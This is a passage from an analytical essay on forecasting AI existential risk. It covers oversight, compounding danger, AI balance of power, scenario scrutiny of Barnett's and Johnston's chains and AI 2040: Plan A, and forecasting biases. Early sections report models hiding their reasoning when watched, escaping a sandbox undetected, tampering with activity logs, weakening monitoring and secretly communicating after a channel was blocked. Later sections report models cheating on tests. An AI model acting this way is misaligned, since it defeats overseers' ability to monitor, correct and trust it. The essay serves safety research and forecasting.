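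That advantage is shrinking. In May 2026, after interviewing 25 experts, AISI warned that oversight could weaken as AI develops (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026, *Loss of Oversight*). By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*) had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

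The Chinese news site ifeng reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, and that the previous record among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no data on how often this happens in ordinary use.

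In another experiment, researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected version, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

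In their own assessments, Google DeepMind also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than the model before it, and OpenAI reported a marked decline for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had also tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of OpenAI's internal work. They described this openly in their written reasoning, however, and METR found no evidence that they had managed to tamper with that reasoning. When OpenAI told agents that a monitor was watching, they wrote down noticeably less.

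AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, and a plan to take over the world would probably need a lot of reasoning. But AISI sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves. It writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that "Alignment is not solved", which makes oversight more important just as it is getting harder. It adds in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well.

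A method with a 90% detection rate on today's mostly cooperative models could have a much lower rate on a badly aligned model that was trying hard to avoid detection.

### Whether short periods of danger add up by 2100

Cappelen and colleagues think oversight would have to be nearly perfect. Every safety method depends on something fallible, such as a person noticing a threat or a switch working. AI also keeps changing, so even if safety methods are usually ahead, it will sometimes gain a capability they can't handle, creating a period of danger until they catch up. Cappelen and colleagues argue that these periods would together make destruction likely over a few thousand years.

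The risks from separate periods compound just as yearly risks do. With one period every 20 years and a 1% risk in each, the total risk over 3,000 years is 78%. By 2100 there would be about four periods, for a total risk of 3.9%. An estimate that ends in 2100 therefore leaves out most of the long-run risk.

If a forecaster gives dangerous AI an 80% chance of arriving and thinks alignment will fail in one of every five such cases, humanity still needs oversight in 16% of futures. For the overall risk to be 1%, oversight can fail in at most 6.25% of those futures. The table shows how low the risk in each dangerous period would have to be.

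| Dangerous periods | Total number | Highest risk allowed in each |
|---|---|---|
| One every 20 years until 2100 | 4 | 1.6% |
| One a year from 2050 to 2100 | 50 | 0.13% |
| One every 20 years for 3,000 years | 150 | 0.04% |

The number of periods depends on how often AI gains capabilities that existing safety methods can't handle, and only indirectly on how much time passes. If AI speeds up AI research, the second half of this century could bring as many of these gains as Cappelen and colleagues would expect over a much longer time. Forecasters can reasonably set most of the argument aside if they expect slow progress, but not if they expect an intelligence explosion.

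This arithmetic also assumes that the risks in different periods are independent. If the main doubt is whether a method of oversight works at all, most of the risk comes in the first few periods, and surviving those is good evidence that humanity will survive the rest. In the extreme case, a method that has a 94% chance of always working and a 6% chance of failing at the first test carries a total risk of 6%, whether there are four periods or 150. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this when they say that small risks tend to accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated.

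Cappelen and colleagues also make an argument that applies well before 2100. If people succeed in making powerful AI safe, developers will use that success to build something more powerful, or trade a little control for a lot more capability. Cappelen and colleagues think this has happened many times already, since developers keep moving on from systems with almost no chance of causing serious harm. To answer this argument, a defender of oversight has to explain how the process ends. Oversight might hold for a few decades, until researchers have learned to align AI properly. It would then need to survive only a few dangerous periods, but the low estimate would depend on alignment eventually succeeding.

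### Many AIs hold each other in balance

If many powerful AIs have different goals, each has a reason to stop the others from taking over. People might survive because no AI can attack them without exposing itself to its rivals. Well-aligned systems could also outnumber the dangerous ones and help find and contain them, as in titotal's scenario in which the first AGI defeats rogue AI. Cappelen and colleagues treat the version without any aligned AIs as an extreme case of oversight, in which stable conflict between AIs takes the place of human supervision.

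The market put this future at no more than 1.3% in any of the three snapshots. One trader called it logically possible but "a bit out there". The low probability may be partly due to the answer's wording, which says that humanity gets a big share of the universe's resources. A balance that left people safe on Earth but with little influence elsewhere would not count as okay, though by many definitions humanity would have survived.

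A balance of power between AIs protects people only if some AI benefits from protecting them. Two rival AIs could avoid fighting by dividing up the world's resources, including the land and energy people use. Humans would be safer if the AIs still needed human workers, or if the AIs relied on a system of law and property that also protected people and was hard to replace. Both protections could weaken as AIs became able to do everything humans do and to write their own agreements.

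AI agents have shown some ability to cooperate without permission. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports OpenAI's disclosure that agents in a security test secretly exchanged messages and found another way to communicate after researchers blocked the first. One agent later tried to hack another company. These agents came from the same company and were working on similar problems, so their cooperation is weak evidence about how rivals would behave. But a million copies of one model may not restrain each other at all. The number of independent systems therefore matters, and it could be small if only a few companies can afford to build the most powerful AI.

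The balance also has to survive changes in relative strength. Cappelen and colleagues think it would face the same periods of danger as human oversight, because one AI could gain a new capability before the others could counter it. Steady competition makes this less likely by keeping the leaders close, but it also pushes everyone to take risks. A forecaster who gives this future much weight therefore has to expect the leading AIs to stay closely matched for decades while they all improve.

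### AI is indifferent to people or finds them cheap to keep

An AI might be indifferent to people. Cappelen and colleagues imagine systems that care only about obscure mathematics, or that leave to explore space and never come back. They also cite the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who asks why an intelligent agent must have desires at all. Grace suggests, more modestly, that AI may have only short-term goals. A player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game has no reason to spend time gathering resources for future games.

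Indifference alone offers little protection. People have driven many species to extinction without wishing them any harm, usually by taking over the places where they lived. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an indifferent AI would still come into conflict with humans, because computers need energy and materials, most goals are easier to achieve with more of both, and people will try to keep control of any AI they build. Even if one system left Earth without harming anyone, AI companies would treat it as a failed product and try to build one they could use. For indifference to protect people, every powerful AI would have to be indifferent, including later ones that companies had designed to stay and take an interest in human affairs.

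Defenders of this future can answer that keeping people alive would take very few of the AI's resources. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so even an AI that wanted to collect all of the Sun's energy would lose almost nothing by leaving people their share. If AI spread to other stars, Earth would be an even smaller part of what it could use. Cappelen and colleagues accept that competition for resources might ease as the number of settled worlds grows. They also describe a future in which AI rules and people live in something like a wildlife refuge. Since people there couldn't threaten the AI, it would give up only the use of their resources by keeping them alive.

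An AI with no reason to keep people alive would not give up even a little to do so. This future therefore requires AI to care about people at least slightly, or to gain something from their survival. Training on human writing might produce that slight concern, which would make this a weaker version of the future in which ordinary training works. Evidence of kindness in today's models supports both futures, and a forecaster who counts it separately for each will count part of the probability of survival twice.

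The market's "strange motivations" answer requires much more than survival, because an AI that nobody could align would have to fill the universe with happy life. Its 33% in December 2025 was therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI would leave people alone on Earth. A commenter in the forum discussion thought that 0.00002% of the attainable value, which an AI might leave to humanity as a kind of pension, would still feel great to the people living on it, but that outcome would be a failure by Yudkowsky's standard.

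An AI that let people live would probably not let them build a rival, so people in the refuge would live under permanent restrictions. Someone who gives extinction 1% and the refuge 5% would report a risk of 1% if they count the refuge as survival, or 6% if they don't.

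## Write one scenario out and question each step

A forecaster who has put 40% on one default future can test that estimate by writing the future out as a story. The story should run from the present to the end of the period the estimate covers, which is 2100 for many estimates, and give rough dates for the main events. One page is enough. Then the forecaster, or preferably somebody who disagrees, goes through the story step by step.

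### Questions for each step

The questions below come from *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the research group Kokotajlo runs. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race to superintelligence. Its members think many AI policy proposals turn out to have serious flaws when someone tries to write a plausible story in which the proposals make the world better.

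Asking "What happens next?" at each step can expose goals that have no plan behind them. Many people want America to beat China to AGI, for example. The writer Gwern asked what the winner would do with a one-year lead: sabotage China's programme by hacking, lobby the United Nations to ban rival AGIs, sell China a licence, or just enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. The question can also reveal bad analogies. Retraining may not work as a response to AGI, even though earlier waves of automation created new jobs for the people they displaced. If AI does all knowledge work and automated researchers then solve robotics, the jobs people retrain for may disappear too. Other proposals, such as a call for "democratic" development of AGI, may turn out to contain little beyond attractive values.

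Survival scenarios often explain why one AGI wouldn't cause extinction but not why later ones wouldn't. In the discussion that Colbourn started, titotal's leading scenario was an AGI too flawed to take over the world. A commenter called Prometheus asked what would then stop someone from building an AGI without those flaws.

*Is every actor following its incentives?* Countries that sign a treaty to stop racing towards AGI will probably look for ways out of it, because they had reasons to race. A survival scenario can also overlook incentives. Another commenter in Colbourn's discussion imagined a human-level AGI that refuses to build anything more powerful because it could not align its successor. Colbourn answered that this AGI would also have to stop every less cautious AGI. One reader of the scrutiny essay objected that leaders such as Trump often act on ego or whim, so national incentives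 are a poor guide to what they will do. The essay allows for actors who make mistakes or fail to coordinate, as long as the story explains why.

*Does the step fit the earlier ones?* While drafting a scenario, the AI Futures Project planned for the US and China to pause AI development before AI could outperform the best programmers. The writers then noticed that the pause would be much harder to agree on without technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it.

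*What if one hopeful assumption fails?* Alignment might be harder than the writer expects, or the head of an AI company might secretly want to be a dictator. Asking this can show that a proposal doesn't address the main problem. Suppose an AI company doubts that its best system is aligned, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The company may lose control of the system if it keeps using it, but will lose its lead if it stops. A law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause would do little to settle that choice. Supporters of the law might reply that they are mainly worried about criminals misusing AI. The two sides can then have a more useful argument about which future is more likely.

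### Testing an estimate instead of a policy

Someone defending a policy can assume that governments adopt it. A forecaster has to include the chance that they don't.

A forecast also has to meet a higher standard than a policy. The AI Futures Project treats a plausible scenario as a minimum requirement for a policy, much as a blueprint is for a builder's bid. For a forecaster, a plausible scenario justifies giving a future a probability above zero, but it isn't enough to justify 40%.

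No story will come true in every detail, so the 40% applies to a group of similar stories. The forecaster should mark the events that survival depends on. If governments in the story sign a treaty in Geneva in 2033, the city is irrelevant and the year may matter a little, but the treaty could be essential to survival. A story can't easily include probabilities (the AI Futures Project mentions how awkward it is to write that something happens "with 38% probability"), but the forecaster can note them in the margin.

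When an essential step looks weak, the forecaster lowers the probability of that family of scenarios and decides which other scenarios should gain the probability it lost. If nearly all of it goes to other scenarios in which humanity survives, the risk estimate stays low even though the original scenario failed badly. The forecaster should also be suspicious of any fix to the scenario that needs several new coincidences.

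### Is the end state secure?

Many survival scenarios stop at a moment when things are going well. A commenter on Grace's essay suggested asking whether each world she described is existentially secure and, if it isn't, what obstacles keep it from becoming secure. Her world in which AI systems trade stocks and help Walmart make money is peaceful, but nothing in it prevents a later developer from building something more dangerous. The commenter, who put the risk at 80%, thought that collecting the obstacles from all of her worlds might persuade readers that catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely.

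The forecaster Eli Lifland made a related complaint in his 2022 *Review of Joseph Carlsmith, 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'*. Carlsmith's report divided the route to catastrophe into six steps. Lifland worried that this framed the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, when the real task is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely and humanity is fulfilling its potential. He thought the framing would bias readers towards low estimates. If any one step fails, catastrophe seems to have been avoided, even if someone could make that step happen ten years later.

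Another commenter on Grace's essay distrusted long lists of obstacles because how much they all matter depends largely on a few underlying questions, such as how fast AI improves and whether alignment is easier than building more capable AI. If ten obstacles are independent and each has a 10% chance of proving fatal, the chance that at least one does is 65%, but it could be as low as 10% if they all depend on the same question.

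An estimate of the risk up to 2100 doesn't strictly require existential security. If a scenario reaches a stable-looking world in 2060, that world has to stay safe for only another 40 years. But to keep the total risk over those years to 0.5% or less, the annual risk has to be about 1 in 8,000 or less. A forecaster who admits that the world of 2060 is insecure needs a reason to expect an annual risk that low.

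### Barnett's ten steps, three and a half years later

Barnett's answer to Colbourn in June 2023 is a good scenario to practise on because it is short, specific and old enough to compare with what has happened since. The table lists all ten steps.

| Barnett's step | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. AI keeps improving, with no sudden jump much larger than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Mixed. Progress sped up, and OpenAI's models went from failing AISI's hardest hacking test to passing it every time within months |
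| 2. Researchers therefore know roughly what AI will soon be able to do and how it could be dangerous | Undercut. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass that test |
| 3. Before AI could take over, governments pass sweeping laws and monitor computing power and software | Partly begun. The EU gained new powers in August 2026, but the main US bills were not law |
| 4. AI companies spend many billions on safety to pass government audits and win public trust | Unclear. Government testers examine some models, but the general system of audits that Barnett imagined does not exist |
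| 5. People are very cautious about using AI where safety is critical, and give it important management roles only once they are comfortable with it | Mixed. Most businesses have changed slowly, but AI companies have handed over much of their own work |
| 6. Training on good behaviour usually produces friendly AI, because being good is simpler than lying | Mixed. Training makes a big difference, but all the models AISI tested cheated, and newer ones often recognise tests |
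| 7. Some misalignment gets past the audits, but it is mostly slight, and most AIs have no wish to kill everyone | Consistent with events so far, though today's AI has not had the power to put this to the test |
| 8. Competition forces people to automate almost every job, including management, which gives AIs effective control of the world | Early signs, mainly at AI companies |
| 9. Wages fall to near zero, and people retire on a large welfare state | Not begun. American employment and wages were still rising |
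| 10. The world keeps changing with AIs in control | Not begun |

Steps 1 and 2 don't fit together as well as Barnett expected. He allowed for fast progress but argued that researchers would see dangers coming unless there was a huge general jump. The failed prediction about the hacking test shows that one important ability can surprise experts even if AI as a whole improves fairly smoothly.

Much of the rest of the scenario depends on the wide-reaching laws in step 3. Without them, companies have no government audits to pass in step 4 and less reason to spend billions on safety. The laws also help to reconcile step 5, where people hand over control cautiously, with step 8, where competition forces them to hand it over anyway. If competition is that strong, something has to restrain it until AI is safe, and regulation is the only strong restraint in the story. Barnett mentions one alternative,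 that governments might take over the development of the most powerful models.

If step 6 fails, the scenario may still fail however cautious people are about jobs. Barnett concedes that his training method would also reward a deceptive AI that behaved well, and he relies on honesty usually being the simpler solution. Experiments on today's models can't settle whether that will still hold for AI that knows when it has enough power to stop pretending.

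AndyMcKenzie, another commenter in Colbourn's discussion, asked whether people would give up control as calmly as steps 8 and 9 suggest. He argued that many would fear an AI takeover and might put great effort into making digital copies of human brains that could compete with AI. Barnett doubted this would work, because AI would be better than people at almost any cognitive task before anyone could simulate a brain, and would be easier to improve. But fear could also lead people to hold on to important jobs or ban AI from them. The story needs a reason why they wouldn't, or why the attempt would fail without a war.

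Step 9 raises a similar question about governments. Kokotajlo argued in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that governments would have less incentive to care about citizens who were "just mouths to feed". A very rich society could easily afford to support everyone, but by then people would have lost their wages and much of their bargaining power.

### What happens after step 10

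Barnett gave no dates and stopped his scenario at step 10, where he said history "has not yet ended", so it leaves out the hardest part. One commenter, aogara, asked how long biological humans would survive after step 10, and how long any group of them could still change civilisation's direction if they wanted to.

Barnett had described one possible sequel a month earlier, in what he called his most likely tale of AI doom. AI and advanced robots go from producing 10% of the world's output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. People retire and cede real power to AIs but keep their official titles. At first almost all the AIs are content to work for humans, although their values differ slightly from human ones. Those values then drift, partly because of environmental pressures and partly because AIs develop their own culture. Eventually the AIs decide to follow different rules, and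 humanity loses its power or dies out. This could take years or decades, and it requires neither deception nor bad initial alignment.

The hopeful scenario and the bad one could be the same for a long time, so a forecaster who checked only the first ten steps might count a world heading for catastrophe as a success.

Barnett gave the bad ending less than an even chance mainly because people could ask AI to predict the drift and suggest how to prevent it. He also listed ways this could fail. There might be no remedy, or only a superintelligence might be able to find one, and by then it could be too late. People might ignore the AI's advice, or fail to coordinate well enough to follow it. A complete survival scenario would include the remedy people choose and the reason it keeps working until 2100. For instance, they might keep a way to take back control, but then they would also need to keep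 understanding the AI-run world well enough to know when to use it.

Suppose a forecaster gives this future a 50% chance and expects AIs to take control in 2050. For this future to add no more than one percentage point to the overall risk, the chance of the bad ending over the next 50 years can be at most 2%, or about 0.4% per decade. Barnett doesn't need a figure that low, because his single-digit estimate covered only a sudden takeover.

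### Johnston's chain and the missing alternatives

David Johnston, who also answered Colbourn, gave a scenario with probabilities. He was at least 99% sure that people would keep preferring controllable AI and make a common-sense investment in keeping it that way. He gave a 65% chance that no sudden change would then break their methods of control. Finally, he gave a 70% chance that politics, with AI's help, would produce an acceptable outcome. Multiplying these gives

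0.99 × 0.65 × 0.70 ≈ 45%.

The whole chain is slightly less likely than not, even though each step is more likely than not. The probability falls further as the scenario gets longer. Ten steps, each 90% likely given the earlier ones, have only a 35% chance of all happening.

Colbourn was much less confident about control. He thought people could control AI only because it was still weaker than they were, and he expected big leaps between generations to suddenly change what control required. Johnston expected methods of control to keep up. The remaining 55% isn't Johnston's probability of doom, because he set a high bar for an acceptable outcome and counted failures unrelated to misalignment. He also thought that people might invest more if control proved harder, and that this might be enough.

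His figures imply the following division.

| Where the chain ends | Probability | Ways humanity could still survive |
|---|---|---|
| People don't invest even a common-sense amount in control | 1% | AI might turn out to be harmless anyway |
| A sudden change breaks their methods of control | 34.7% | They invest much more, or stop AI development in time |
| Control holds but politics goes badly | 19.3% | The bad outcome is temporary or falls short of catastrophe |
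| Everything in the chain goes well | 45% | Humanity has already survived |

Johnston gave the harder-but-successful worlds somewhat less weight than his main scenario, without settling on a number. If extra effort restored control in 60% of the cases where it broke, and politics then went well 70% of the time, these worlds would add about 15 percentage points, for a total of 60%. For the risk of catastrophe to be 1%, humanity would have to avoid catastrophe in about 98% of the futures outside the main chain. That may be reasonable if most of them are merely disappointing. But the forecaster has to examine those futures, because adding detail to the main scenario can't justify the 1% figure.

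The multiplication doesn't count specifically against optimism, either. The probability of a ten-step story of catastrophe shrinks in the same way, and anyone estimating the total risk must also add up the other routes to catastrophe. Johnston warned readers not to take his probabilities too seriously, and they are most useful for finding where people disagree. He and Colbourn disagreed mainly about the 65%.

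### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed survival scenario so far is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that the PDF has 90 pages and that Thomas Larsen, one of six authors, had the final say on its content. In the scenario, the US and China delay superintelligence from about 2030 until 2040. Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo" and that development should take many years, perhaps a decade, rather than one year.

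AI is the main issue in the 2028 American election. In 2029 the new president proposes a deal, and China accepts. The two countries declare where their AI chips are, inspect each other's data centres and pause all training of new models. Training resumes in 2030 under rules that require companies to publish almost all their AI research. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, development pauses again so that huge numbers of these AIs can work on alignment. In 2040 people hand more and more power to AIs, and careful development of superintelligence begins.

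The scenario makes America wise "by narrative fiat" but has its rivals follow their incentives, as Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). China agrees to the deal because it shares some of America's fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Neither side has to trust the other, because each can see what the other's data centres are doing and could destroy the other's new ones if the deal collapsed. To make that possible, China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia.

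Alexander also explains why the delay doesn't last longer. Arms-control treaties tend to break down, and hidden chips might eventually be enough for a secret project. Better chips and methods will also make dangerous AI easier to build. While the deal lasts, guards and technical barriers keep the AIs inside secure data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do. The authors hope this will produce AI that people can understand better and perhaps prove to be aligned.

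The end state is supposed to be secure. In Alexander's account, aligned AIs get final control over things like nuclear weapons, so that no human can start a war or stage a coup, while elected and other leaders continue to make policy. Hamamoto reports that by then people could no longer shut down all the AIs. This is close to Barnett's step 10, but with a decade of intensive alignment research before it. If that research succeeds, the handover removes several of the dangers that remain in other scenarios, but if the research has an undetected flaw, people may have no way to correct it.

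### Why it is a recommendation, and how likely it is

The AI Futures Project's short announcement *AI 2040* (2026) describes the scenario as "what we think should happen, not what will happen". Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that readers should treat the key recommendations as recommendations and nearly everything else as a prediction of what would follow from them, though he admitted that the boundary could have been clearer. For example, the scenario gives Americans a much larger share of AI's wealth than foreigners because the group thought that was realistic, although it would prefer equal shares in the long run.

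80,000 Hours reports that the authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, those figures imply only about a 4 to 17% chance of surviving this way. The estimates vary. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his mind about how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. Greenblatt (2025), another author, put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under an earlier version of Plan A and 75% in a world with almost no effort to prevent one.

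Hamamoto gives a fuller set of figures from a supplement by Lifland, who is also an author. The middle column shows the range of odds across five authors. The right column shows Lifland's odds, which assume that the US attempts the plan from early 2029.

| What the US does | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: a verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% |
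| Sabotages China's AI programme to gain time | 8–15% | 50% |
| Slows its own companies through regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| Lets the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% |
| Races at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

Lifland calls these rough guesses, and the authors disagree about them. On slightly looser assumptions, their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover in the race range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt). A forecaster with a low estimate can use the table by replacing the numbers on the right. Anyone who accepts a 25 to 50% chance of the race and estimates the total risk at 1% can put the risk in the race at no more than 2 to 4%, while Lifland puts it at 75%. Plan A's chance of success matters far less to a low estimate, because the race is so much more likely.

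### Playing it out and picking it apart

The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Each player follows the incentives of a role, which helps to find steps that real actors would not take. In most exercises, the story began a few months before AI could automate AI research. Kokotajlo said that players usually raced, put AIs in charge of more and more, and tried to stop only when it was too late. About ten exercises began with America and China already interested in Plan A, and these went much better on average.

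Some of those still ended badly. In roughly two games, governments restricted computing power without requiring openness about research. Alignment made little progress, a new American administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game, people aligned the AIs, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader. The games are better evidence about politics than about alignment, because the person playing the AIs often decides whether they are aligned.

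Many critics questioned the politics. Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside personal interest and greed. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a post on Dave Friedman's blog, argues that access to American research might attract China but would make the deal unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that preserved America's lead would look to China like containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, objects that the plan explains how governments would see what everyone is doing but includes no procedures for deciding what to allow.

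Kokotajlo accepts some of this. He told 80,000 Hours that he now wishes the scenario had begun with American regulation, which would make a later offer to China more credible. He thinks publishing nearly all AI research is probably the least likely part of the plan. He thinks the plan is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous AI by mistake. The next most likely failure is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan.

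In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the scenario, one reader feared that researchers would publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, so controlling large data centres would no longer be enough. The reader wanted to restrict the spread of research and place Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another commenter asked what would happen after such a discovery, since both governments would know the method and each could secretly use it. An author replied that the plan does try to slow the discovery of better methods, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

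*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes a broader complaint from Krier, a policy expert. He said that it isn't hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome, and that Plan A mixes description, prediction and recommendation. He also doubted its economics, including growth of 50% in a single year. The response argues that writing a coherent scenario is very difficult, because ideas often had to be dropped when they conflicted with other parts of the plan. That is evidence that the scenario is consistent, as it needs to be, but a consistent scenario can still be very unlikely.

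Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) also includes reactions from both ends of the debate. Nate Soares, who favours a complete shutdown of AI development, called Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but expected people and AIs working on alignment together to settle on wrong answers. The safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn at first felt too many unlikely things had to go right, then decided this reflected how hard the problem is. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he did not know where to start, because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be close to all-powerful.

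Lee's reaction matters most for low estimates. Plan A responds to a danger that many people with low estimates don't expect, so few of them would give it much weight. They would have to write out a different future in similar detail, in which AI stays limited or turns out to be easy to control, and continue it past 2040 to the end of the century.

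## How listing and writing scenarios distorts judgement

*AI 2040: Plan A* takes 90 pages to describe a future that its authors give at most about a one in five chance. Someone who has just read it may feel that this future is likelier, because the detail makes it easy to picture. Listing possibilities also changes how probable they seem, and so does dividing an event into steps. Psychologists have studied these effects since the 1970s, mostly with questions about illnesses, elections and cars. Some of the effects would raise an estimate of AI risk, and others would lower it.

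### Detail makes a story seem likelier

Governments can't be more likely to ban AI because of a terrible accident than to ban it for any reason at all. In general,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a more detailed version of an event to be more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found it among 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The second estimate was more than three times as high, although adding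 the invasion could only make the outcome less probable.

Many low estimates of AI risk are about this size, including the sceptics' 0.12%. The effect was smaller for less extreme probabilities. When 245 students judged the chance of a North American flood that would drown more than 1,000 people, the average was 2.2% if the question gave no cause and 3.1% if it named a Californian earthquake as the cause.

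Tversky and Kahneman concluded from other problems of this kind that adding a cause raises people's estimates most when the cause explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind straight away. An accident that frightens governments into a ban fits this description, as does an AI that hides its goals until it is strong enough to act on them. If adding such a detail raises a forecaster's estimate, either the forecaster had forgotten a real cause, and the estimate for the outcome alone should rise too, or the scenario is less likely than it feels.

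Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios favour outcomes with a single connected path, such as a plan that succeeds. A careful plan can be just as likely to fail, but it may fail in many ways, each improbable. Plan A could collapse because of hidden chips, a war over Taiwan or a regulator's mistake, and none of these makes as good a story as the plan succeeding.

Imagining an event can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Imagining a good season made them more likely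 to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but didn't change how many games they predicted the team would win. Students who also explained the imagined event gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it, so imagining a scenario may affect forecasters even if they haven't found any reasons to believe it.

The AI Futures Project warns that its own scenarios carry this risk. Writers who have described one future in detail will find it easier to imagine than futures nobody has written about. They may also grow more confident while still confused about parts they glossed over. The group's main remedy is to write several scenarios with different starting conditions. A forecaster with a low estimate should have at least one scenario end in catastrophe, and put as much work into it as into the others.

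### Listing the ways something could happen raises its probability

Lists inflate probabilities even when no item on them is a story. The best-known explanation comes from Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994). On this theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. If *s* is the support, then

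judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

Describing an outcome as a list of ways it could happen usually makes the evidence for it seem stronger, so people judge it more probable. This is called the unpacking effect. Listing ways humanity could survive therefore tends to raise the judged probability of survival and lower that of catastrophe, while listing ways AI could destroy humanity does the reverse.

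Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, showed how large this distortion can be among experts. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
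| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

Exactly one of the four outcomes had to happen, so the estimates should have added up to 100%, not 164%. Each estimate was also higher than the frequency in the medical literature. When the same researchers gave medical students only two possibilities, the excess disappeared: one group put the patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78% and another put the chance of dying during it at 21%, for a total of 99%. Someone who judges, on four different days, four scenarios in which humanity survives AI could easily give them a total of 164% too, and would notice only on adding them up.

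*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains the same pattern by random error. Suppose people estimate a probability by recalling cases and counting them, and miscount each case with probability *d*. An event that makes up a share *p* of the cases then gets an average estimate of

(1 − 2d) × p + d.

Each extra estimate adds the error rate *d* to the total, so splitting an event into *n* parts raises the total by (n − 1) × *d*. With an error rate of 2%, the estimates for five parts add up to eight percentage points more than the estimate for the whole. With only two outcomes the errors cancel, as they did for the medical students. This explanation favours low estimates more than support theory does, because an error rate of 2% would turn a risk of 1% into an average estimate of about 3% even without a list. This happens because there are many more cases of survival to miscount as catastrophe than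 the other way round.

Unpacking can also lower an estimate. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes a 2004 experiment in which people judged death from disease less likely when the question mentioned pneumonia, an improbable cause, followed by diabetes, cirrhosis and other diseases. Unlikely examples seem to lower people's estimates for the whole category. A forecaster who illustrates "other ways to survive" with a rescue by aliens may therefore give those other ways too low a probability.

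Writing a probability beside each item in a list can make the overall outcome seem less likely. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told 390 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some of them also read the names of seven kinds of flea that could transmit it, and others read the names with a probability for each, such as 8%. The probabilities added up to the same 58%, but the people who saw them thought the infection less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor also found the effect for good outcomes. Nine survival scenarios at 11% each may therefore feel less reassuring than a 99% chance of survival.

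Experienced forecasters have this problem too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. He distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many. The foxes were better forecasters overall, but the scenarios swayed them more. They found so many different futures plausible that their probabilities added up to well over 1, while hedgehogs more easily dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theory. Superforecasters tend to think like foxes, so people with good records on short-range questions may even be more easily swayed by scenarios.

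### People drift towards equal shares

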